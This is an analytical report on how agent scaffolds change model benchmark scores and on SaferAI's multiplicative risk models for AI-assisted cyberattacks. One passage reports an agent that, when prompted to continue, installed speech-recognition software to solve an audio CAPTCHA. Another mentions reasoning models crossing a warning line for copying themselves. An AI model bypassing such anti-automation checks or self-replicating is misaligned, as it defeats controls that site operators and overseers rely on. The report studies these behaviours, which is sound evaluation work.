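Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) partly to make such comparisons. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The benchmarks cover web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. Most used a scaffold designed for their tasks. Three also used a "generalist" scaffold with the same tools and prompts throughout, and one web benchmark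 used two specialised scaffolds. The leaderboard has since grown to more than 26,000 runs, though the team has paused adding new models while it studies reliability.

Specialised scaffolds beat the generalist scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results and in 11 of 12 on one about fixing software, but the generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24. On the web benchmark, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, which controls the browser through automation software, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots, so no single figure for the benefit of BrowserUse would fit both companies' models.

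Reasoning effort, the computing power that a model may use for thinking, is also an affordance. Kapoor and colleagues raised it for four models and found that accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. The high setting gave Anthropic's models only 4,096 tokens for reasoning, in tasks that often used hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the finding may not extend to larger increases. A newer leaderboard from Snorkel AI lists two runs of GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By one of the leaderboard's measures, the model solved 29.1% of programming checkpoints at medium effort and 31.6% at extra-high effort, which cost nearly three times as much. The two runs used different versions of Codex, which may account for some of the difference.

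### Two models in two scaffolds

One of HAL's benchmarks, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives an agent the code from a published scientific paper. The agent must install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. HAL lists scores for two Anthropic models, released three months apart, on its pages for *CORE-Agent*, the team's specialised scaffold, and *Claude Code*, Anthropic's commercial coding agent.

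| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| Average | 46.7% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The main effect of the model, the difference between the row averages, is 13.3 percentage points in favour of Opus 4.5. The main effect of the scaffold is also 13.3 points, in favour of Claude Code. But switching to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 35.6 points and lowered Opus 4.1's by 8.9. The interaction, the difference between those two changes, is about 44 points and accounts for 58% of the variance among the four scores. The model and the scaffold account for 21% each.

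The order of the models reverses between scaffolds, so rescaling the scores could not remove the interaction between model and scaffold. However, each score comes from one run of 45 tasks, and Opus 4.1 leads by only four tasks in CORE-Agent, which could easily be chance. If we treat the results as independent, the interaction is about three times its standard error, so the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence for the reversal.

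Two other Claude models also gained from the switch, Sonnet 4 by 17.8 points and Sonnet 4.5 by 24.4. Opus 4.1 therefore fell from first of the four models to last, while the other three kept their order.

In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025, the HAL team was unsure what caused these results. It suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Tuning of the 4.5 models can't be the whole explanation, because the older Sonnet 4 also gained. The team had planned HAL assuming that one scaffold could serve many models, but now doubted this. It also corrected grading errors, which raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95%. The table keeps the original grading because the leaderboard gives a corrected score only for that combination.

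### METR's comparison

Claude Code did not help Opus 4.5 in every case. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared commercial agents with METR's own scaffolds on the tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has several copies of the model propose and rate actions before each step.

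METR then randomly resampled the results many times. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The benefit of an affordance therefore depends on the model, the tasks and what the affordance replaces. METR also points out that people mostly use the commercial agents interactively, while its tests involve no user. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering more help, even though no user was present.

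### When the model explains most of the variation

The best evidence for rating models and scaffolds separately comes from Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 143 leaderboard runs on version 2.0, with 55 models and 45 scaffolds. He described the chance P of completing a task as

log(P / (1 − P)) = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty

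The pair term is the part of a result left unexplained by the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's contribution. Models accounted for 88% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 8% and pairs for 4%. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that model and scaffold effects simply add, but the departure was small. When Bulut hid a run and predicted its success rate from other runs of the same model and scaffold, the average error was 4.1 percentage points. Predicting it from the average of the model's other runs alone gave an error of 4.9 points, so knowing the scaffold added little.

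On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the scaffolds' share seemed much larger, at 38%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so it is nearly impossible to separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds'. Among the runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, the scaffolds' share was 14%. Teams also choose which pairs of model and scaffold to submit, so poor matches may be missing from both leaderboards.

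Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided that selection in *Finding the Right Fit* by running every combination of five models and four scaffolds themselves. The table gives the share of 63 tasks from the newer Terminal-Bench 4 that each pair completed.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
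| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

Splitting the variance of these twenty scores gives a result similar to Bulut's. The model accounts for 88%, the scaffold for 2%, and particular combinations of model and scaffold, together with chance, for 10%. But Claude leads GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 in PI. For those two models alone, combinations and chance account for 46% of the variance and the model for 42%.

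The model's share is high in the full table because the five models differ so much. DeepSeek V4 Pro would lose to GPT-6 Astra in any of these scaffolds. Which of the two strongest models is better depends on the scaffold. Each pair made only one counted attempt at each task, so some of the smaller differences in the table are probably due to chance.

Matching each model to its own scaffold may still help only a little. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. They used some of the tasks to choose each model's best scaffold and tested the choices on the rest. Compared with one shared scaffold, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and hardly changed the average score. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found one scaffold, OpenCode, that suited three models about equally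 well. A single good scaffold is therefore a reasonable starting point for a general comparison.

### Why a tool helps some models more than others

Some tools make up for a skill or habit that a model lacks. In one task that Li and colleagues used, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. It sent a script to an image editor but left out the instruction that closes the program, so the command never finished. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so the run hung with no output until the 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but that scaffold stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the missing instruction, checked the image and passed.

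GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on 56 to 67% of its commands in PI, so an automatic limit would add less for that model.

Other tools help only models that have enough skill to use them. In *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 points out of 100 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, while none of the other nine models varied by more than 9.5 points across the seven scaffolds. Goose has no separate tool for reading text files, but every model could read them through its command line. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, and 68 of those were attempts to read a file. Other models used the command line instead.

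A formula can combine these two mechanisms. Let c be a model's chance of success without a tool, u its chance of using the tool properly, and t the chance that the tool, properly used, rescues a task that would otherwise fail. If these chances are independent, the tool raises the success rate by

u × t × (1 − c)

The figures below are invented, with t = 0.8 for every model.

| Model | Success without the tool (c) | Proper use of the tool (u) | Gain from the tool |
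|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The same tool would rank high for the middling model and low for the other two.

Training can also tie a model to one scaffold. Developers often run reinforcement learning inside a single scaffold, so the model learns both the tasks and the scaffold's conventions, such as the format of commands and the order in which earlier steps appear. In a new scaffold, it may choose the right action but write it in a format that the software rejects.

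Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested how agents cope with a changed scaffold in simulated household tasks. In the original scaffold, an agent used the command "Go" to reach a drawer. In the changed one, it had to use "ReceptacleControl" and specify "navigate_to" as the action, and "Go" produced only an error message. Agents trained in a scaffold that gave them little guidance did well until this change, then got much worse. Agents trained with fuller guidance, such as a list of the actions available at each step, adapted better. Adding the guidance only after training helped less than including it from the start.

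Developers can vary the scaffold during training to reduce this dependence, as *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes, but that may not be enough. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), models trained in several scaffolds still performed very differently from one scaffold to another.

Evidence is mixed on whether leading models perform best in their own company's scaffold. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code gave Claude its best score on two of three benchmarks, while Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its best. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared companies' own scaffolds with a neutral one on 570 cases and found no clear average difference for Claude, GPT or Qwen. Even so, Qwen succeeded on 75 cases only in its own scaffold and on 59 only in the neutral one.

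### Using the best scaffold for each model

Evaluators worry about under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that fails to bring out what it can do. One remedy is to try several scaffolds and keep each model's highest score:

capability of a model = the maximum, over scaffolds, of its score

One way to compare models is to use each model's highest score across scaffolds. The elicitation rule in the European Code of Practice has a similar aim. On Terminal-Bench 4, this approach gives GPT-6 Astra 60.3%, Claude Opus 5 57.1% and GLM-5.3 42.9%, and the ranking no longer shows the interaction between model and scaffold. The highest score is the right one for judging whether a model could enable an attack at all, since a skilled attacker can choose the scaffold.

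The highest score found so far is only a lower limit on what the model could achieve. HAL reported 42% for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench about a week before it announced 78%. A high score can also be misleading. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results of a customer-service scaffold after finding that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

Keeping only the maximum score also leaves out cost. On a HAL benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the price. Someone with a fixed budget could make about five attempts with o4-mini for each attempt with GPT-5, and might well succeed more often with o4-mini. A higher price also doesn't reliably buy a better result. GPT-6 Astra got its best score on Terminal-Bench 4 in PI, at $4.66 per task, and a lower score in DeepSeek Harness, at $19.94 per task.

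Real users may not have the best scaffold. If a company runs Claude Opus 5 in PI, the agent completes 30% of the tasks, about half the model's best score. For that company, GPT-6 Astra is twice as capable, although the two models' best scores are only 3 points apart.

The scaffold can change what a model will do as well as what it can do. In another task from Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs. In three scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of them ended the run there, and the model scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically prompted it to continue. The model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and got full marks. An evaluator who kept only the best score would record a success and miss that the model had first stopped to ask the user.

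*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found signs of a similar dependence in how well models follow banking rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next had the highest compliance rate of the models tested when the scaffold included a reviewer, and the lowest when models had to search for the policy. The evidence that scaffolds affected the models differently was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

Scaffolds that nobody has built yet are a further problem, especially for models that outsiders can retrain. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes a new scaffold that let a web agent make two clicks in one step. The trained agent at first did worse with this scaffold, but further training produced the best agent in the comparison. A search that tested scaffolds only on the existing model would have rejected it.

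### What to rank

For a single deployment, the panel should specify the scaffold in the scenario and rank the model's capabilities within it. It can then rank affordances for that model by removing or adding them one at a time and repeating the test. When two affordances do the same job, such as a time limit and an automatic retry, the panel should also remove both together, because either may hide the effect of losing the other.

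Model-scaffold pairs belong in the table when the panel is comparing models of similar strength or when users can choose the scaffold. Testing every pair is expensive, so the panel could start by testing each model with the scaffold in use and the best one known for that model. The gap between the two scores also indicates how important it is to stop users from changing the scaffold. In a deployment that uses PI, the Terminal-Bench gap is 27 points for Claude Opus 5 and zero for GPT-6 Astra, so preventing such changes would rank high for Claude and low for GPT.

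## Risk models that combine separately scored factors

A rough ranking of phenomena was enough for reactor panels because a tested computer code recombined the ones they kept. The nearest AI equivalent is a risk model, which calculates expected harm from separate estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they succeed with AI help and how much damage they do. The non-profit SaferAI has published some of the most detailed ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine, each for one kind of attacker, target and method, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.

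### From a benchmark to a sum of money

Each model multiplies four quantities:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The fullest example is ransomware against small companies. A criminal group of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands payment. Murray and colleagues began with a baseline in which AI gives no useful help. From police, government and industry figures, they estimated that 10 such groups each make 200 attempts a year, that each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and that each success does about $0.8 million of damage. The total is about $102 million a year.

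The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of passing each included step, since an attack fails if any of them fails. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue. Experts estimate the chance of passing each step given that the attacker has passed the one before. This avoids the main weakness of the independent-steps model, provided the experts really do imagine an attacker who has got that far.

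SaferAI stores the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each uncertain quantity to those that depend directly on it. Each quantity has a set of probabilities for every state of the quantities pointing to it. In the ransomware network, arrows run from two benchmark scores to ten factors, and from the factors to the harm. The benchmarks are Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that people had reported for a reward.

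No data connect these scores to real attacks, so SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses expert judgement, citing nuclear practice as a precedent. An expert might estimate the chance that a group breaks in if its AI can solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty, and give the lowest and highest plausible values for that chance. To combine the experts' estimates, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times.

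The table starts at the level of the best AI agent in late 2025, which Murray and colleagues equated with the 14th easiest of BountyBench's 47 tasks, and ends at the level of an AI that can solve the hardest. The Cybench level rises at the same time. Each cell gives the most likely value and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the simulated results. The estimates come from five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that SaferAI prompted to play cybersecurity specialists.

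| Quantity | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking in | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Number of groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Annual harm | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

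If only the most likely value for the chance of breaking in changed, harm would rise by about 16%. When every factor changes, the most likely harm nearly doubles, but this increase is small compared with the uncertainty. The top of the range for late 2025 is about 200 times the bottom, and the two ranges overlap almost completely. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

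### Which factor comes first

The ranking depends on which part of each range a panel looks at. Multiplying the most likely values of the steps gives a chance of success that rises by less than a third between the two columns, but the most likely chance of success in the simulation nearly triples, because the ranges are lopsided and most of the change is at their lower ends. For example, the most likely value for execution, the step in which the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine, dips from 61% to 60% as AI improves, while its low estimate rises from 10% to 23%, the largest proportional increase of any step. A panel could therefore rank execution last by the change in its most likely value or first by the change in its low estimate.

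Murray and colleagues ranked factors by Shapley values, which divide a total by averaging what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could change. They worked in logarithms, and because the model multiplies its factors, each factor's share depends only on how many times larger that factor became. Shapley values add up to the total for any formula, so the fact that they do here is not evidence that the factors act separately in real attacks. Even on a logarithmic scale, which makes the factors easier to separate, no factor ranked first in all nine scenarios. A factor that was crucial in one scenario could be insignificant in another, or even reduce the harm.

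The order also changed with the level of AI. SaferAI's later post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, measures how much of an obstacle each step is by its share of the improbability of the whole attack:

share of step t = ln pₜ / (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)

Human experts supplied the estimates for this analysis. Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading to other machines. With the best AI of late 2025, spreading was the bigger obstacle. Breaking in was the second-largest obstacle in both cases, but it mattered less with an AI that solved the hardest tasks.

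SaferAI may have missed another candidate because, to save effort, it did not ask how AI would change any factor whose baseline probability was already at least 85%. Four steps, including collecting the data and sending it out of the network, therefore keep almost the same values at both levels of AI. None of the four could rank high alone, but if AI made all of them certain to succeed, the chance of a successful attack would rise by about 63%, based on their most likely values. Varying the four steps as a group, as the reactor study did with its 16 minor inputs, would have revealed this kind of effect.

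### What the models treat as independent

SaferAI's models draw all the factors at random at once, which resembles the joint sampling that replaced Westinghouse's superposition allowance. In the reactor case, though, a computer code calculated how the sampled inputs affected one another. SaferAI's models multiply the sampled values, except for some alternative techniques within a step, so one factor can influence another only through the experts' estimates or a shared benchmark score.

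| Simplification | How it could fail | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers of attackers and attempts do not depend on success or damage | Profitable attacks attract more criminals | Anything that raises profit moves up |
| Each step either succeeds or fails | A clumsy break-in leaves traces that make later steps harder | Stealth moves up |
| Defences stay the same | Companies spend more on security as losses grow | Skills that defenders can easily counter move down |
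| One benchmark is enough for each factor | Hacking puzzles say little about how well an AI negotiates a ransom | Extortion may be far too high or too low |
| Attackers have unrestricted use of the AI | Safeguards stop some of them | Access becomes a gate in front of every factor that AI improves |

A hypothetical example shows how much the first simplification could matter. Suppose the number of attempts criminals make is proportional to the square root of their profit per attempt. Doubling their chance of success would then multiply the harm by about 2.8, because they would also make more attempts. If the damage per attack doubled because of victims' repair bills, the harm would only double, because criminals don't collect that money. SaferAI's models give the two changes equal weight.

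*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, says that the assumption of independent parameters is "rarely justified". Murray co-wrote the paper, so this is partly self-criticism. The paper also says that modellers keep making the assumption because so many pairs of parameters might be correlated. A model with five parameters has ten such pairs, and a model with ten has 45. In a discussion under SaferAI's post, Krys, another of its researchers, says that statistical tools could link the factors but would need more estimates from experts, and that poor estimates might do more harm than good.

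A Bayesian network can be more complex than this. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to decide when a cyber risk has become unacceptable. Jackson and colleagues describe a design for this purpose in which defences have their own place in the diagram, so that a stronger defence can reduce the effect of an attacker's skill. The drawback is again the number of estimates required. A yes-or-no quantity with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly represent losses that lead to better defences, which then reduce losses.

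### Three ways to avoid multiplying

Other methods combine factors without calculating a total. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, analyse each threat by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. A threat becomes real only through a particular combination of the three, so all three are necessary. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses this analysis to set a "red line" in each area of risk, which marks an intolerable outcome, and a "yellow line", which gives early warning of it. None of the 18 models the laboratory tested crossed a red line, but several reasoning models crossed the yellow line for copying themselves.

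Once the lines are in place, the laboratory mostly measures the model. It did not rate collusion between AI agents, explaining that this risk can't be assessed from the relationship between capability and risk alone. A fixed line also assumes that all attackers need about the same model capability. If a well-funded team can make up for a weak model, the line is too high for that team, and the threat source should rank above the capability.

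In April 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a method for AI inspired by probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how often a complex system will fail. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge, affordances and areas of impact. For each entry, they consider how it might be a bottleneck, how it interacts with other entries, and what harm could come from the system being good or bad at it. They then trace the pathway from the entry to a harm in society, place the risk in a band instead of giving an exact probability, and collect the results in a report card.

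Here the assessors judge each pathway as a whole, so they account for an interaction only if they think of it, as in the reactor panels that compared phenomena in pairs. The list can also count the same pathway twice. If a harm needs both a skill and internet access, its pathway can produce a high band under each heading, and a reader who treats the two as separate dangers will overrate both. Ranking whole pathways would avoid this but would not show a developer which entry to change.

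The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described bottleneck assessments in the same month. In these, an evaluator focuses on the step that most limits attackers and tests whether the model removes that limit. The method is sound if every attacker has to complete that step. If attackers can avoid it, or if the evaluator has picked the wrong step, a reassuring result means little, and untested steps may deserve the top ranks. The changing obstacles in SaferAI's ransomware model suggest that evaluators would have to choose the step again for each level of AI. This may be even harder in biology, where *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that AI's help is uneven and differs between stages of the work. For cyberattacks, it cites evidence that success rises fairly regularly with a model's capability.

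### No outcomes to test against

The most serious objection to all these methods is that nobody has shown they predict harm. Reactor engineers could compare their code with tests on scaled-down plants, but SaferAI says in its post that it has not yet compared its models with data on real incidents.

Even the comparison would be difficult because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, incident reports often omit the attackers' tools, estimates of damage differ widely between sources, and criminals now use AI in ways nobody can see. The last problem will grow, because estimating what AI adds requires a baseline of attacks without it. Tests on simulated networks, such as AISI's, come closest to the reactor engineers' integral tests, but they measure only the chance of success, one of the four quantities SaferAI multiplies.

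Murray and colleagues made one rough check of their baseline. Their ten ransomware groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to everyone they believed to be in the business, that gives $600 million, compared with a published figure of $813 million for 2024. The totals agree reasonably well, but this doesn't test the separate factors behind them. Because there are no good data on failed attacks, they made one of their estimates of the number of attempts by dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. A rate of 5% with twice as many attempts would have fitted the records just as well. The check therefore can't help a defender decide whether to make attacks rarer or less successful.

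There is more evidence on whether different estimators agree. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists SaferAI approached took part, giving estimates before and after a group discussion. Their estimates covered only the ransomware scenario for small companies, and the exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000. The simulated experts produced the AI estimates for the other eight scenarios.

For the one scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounds these gaps, and two factors at 30% of the human value make the result eleven times smaller. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total harm was in places more than ten times the simulated one. The two groups could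 therefore agree closely on every step of the attack and still disagree about the risk, because they disagreed about how many people would attack, how often, and at what cost to the victims.

Some of the simulated results look like errors. With better AI, the most likely estimate of the chance of successful extortion fell from 34% to 30%, although SaferAI had told the simulated experts that the better AI could do everything the weaker one could. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm was lower with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts believing that current AI would get in the attackers' way, and partly to their giving narrower and more even ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. A factor's rank can therefore depend on how an estimator expresses uncertainty.

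The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. When their estimates were far from the group's average, some experts widened their ranges, as a careful estimator would, but others hardly did.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests simulated panels by asking them about results on three cybersecurity benchmarks, where the right answers are known, and by comparing them with human experts. It calls the findings encouraging. If they hold up, SaferAI's method will take far fewer resources to apply, but accurate estimates of the individual factors would not show whether multiplying them gives an accurate estimate of the overall risk.

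### The case for a stated structure

SaferAI responds that nuclear risk assessment also began with numbers few people trusted. In 1975, the NRC published WASH-1400, which estimated the probability of severe reactor accidents by tracing combinations of smaller failures. Critics attacked it, and the NRC withdrew part of its support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year began with minor events. Because the study stated its assumptions, critics could identify the ones they rejected, and later engineers could replace them.

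This comparison is fairer than the one with reactor codes, because the analysts of 1975 also had no series of meltdowns to check their total against. But they had records of how often pumps and valves failed. SaferAI's experts have no comparable records for estimating the chance that a criminal using a particular AI gains administrator rights. Updating a model also requires evidence that could prove it wrong, and at present most of that evidence would be more expert opinion.

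A commenter named Fabien argued under SaferAI's post that experts who know what a model can do should simply estimate the total damage. He said a fixed formula leaves out the considerations that matter most, such as a surge in attacks once they become profitable or a strong response from defenders, while an expert can include them. He also doubted that agreement on narrow questions was a good sign. He reasoned that if experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the modeller's choice of formula hides that disagreement.

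Krys replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind. He conceded that any gain in accuracy might be lost when the model combines the answers. SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the directly estimated totals to find where its breakdown is unrealistic. This would test the combining rule, though not against actual outcomes.

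Asking experts directly for risk estimates provides much less information for a ranking. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical levels of ability. Because the fivefold increase is for those abilities combined, it doesn't show which of them matters most. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports that experts' median estimate of annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, but that they disagreed about which safeguards would reduce the risk most.

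An explicit model is useful for ranking factors even if its total is badly wrong, because a panel can change the combining rule and see which factors change rank. The panel could make the number of attempts depend on profit, let defences respond to losses, or add a gate for access to the AI, and then run the same estimates through each version. A factor that ranks first in any plausible version should stay near the top of the list until there is evidence against that version, much as disputed phenomena did in the L-Reactor table.
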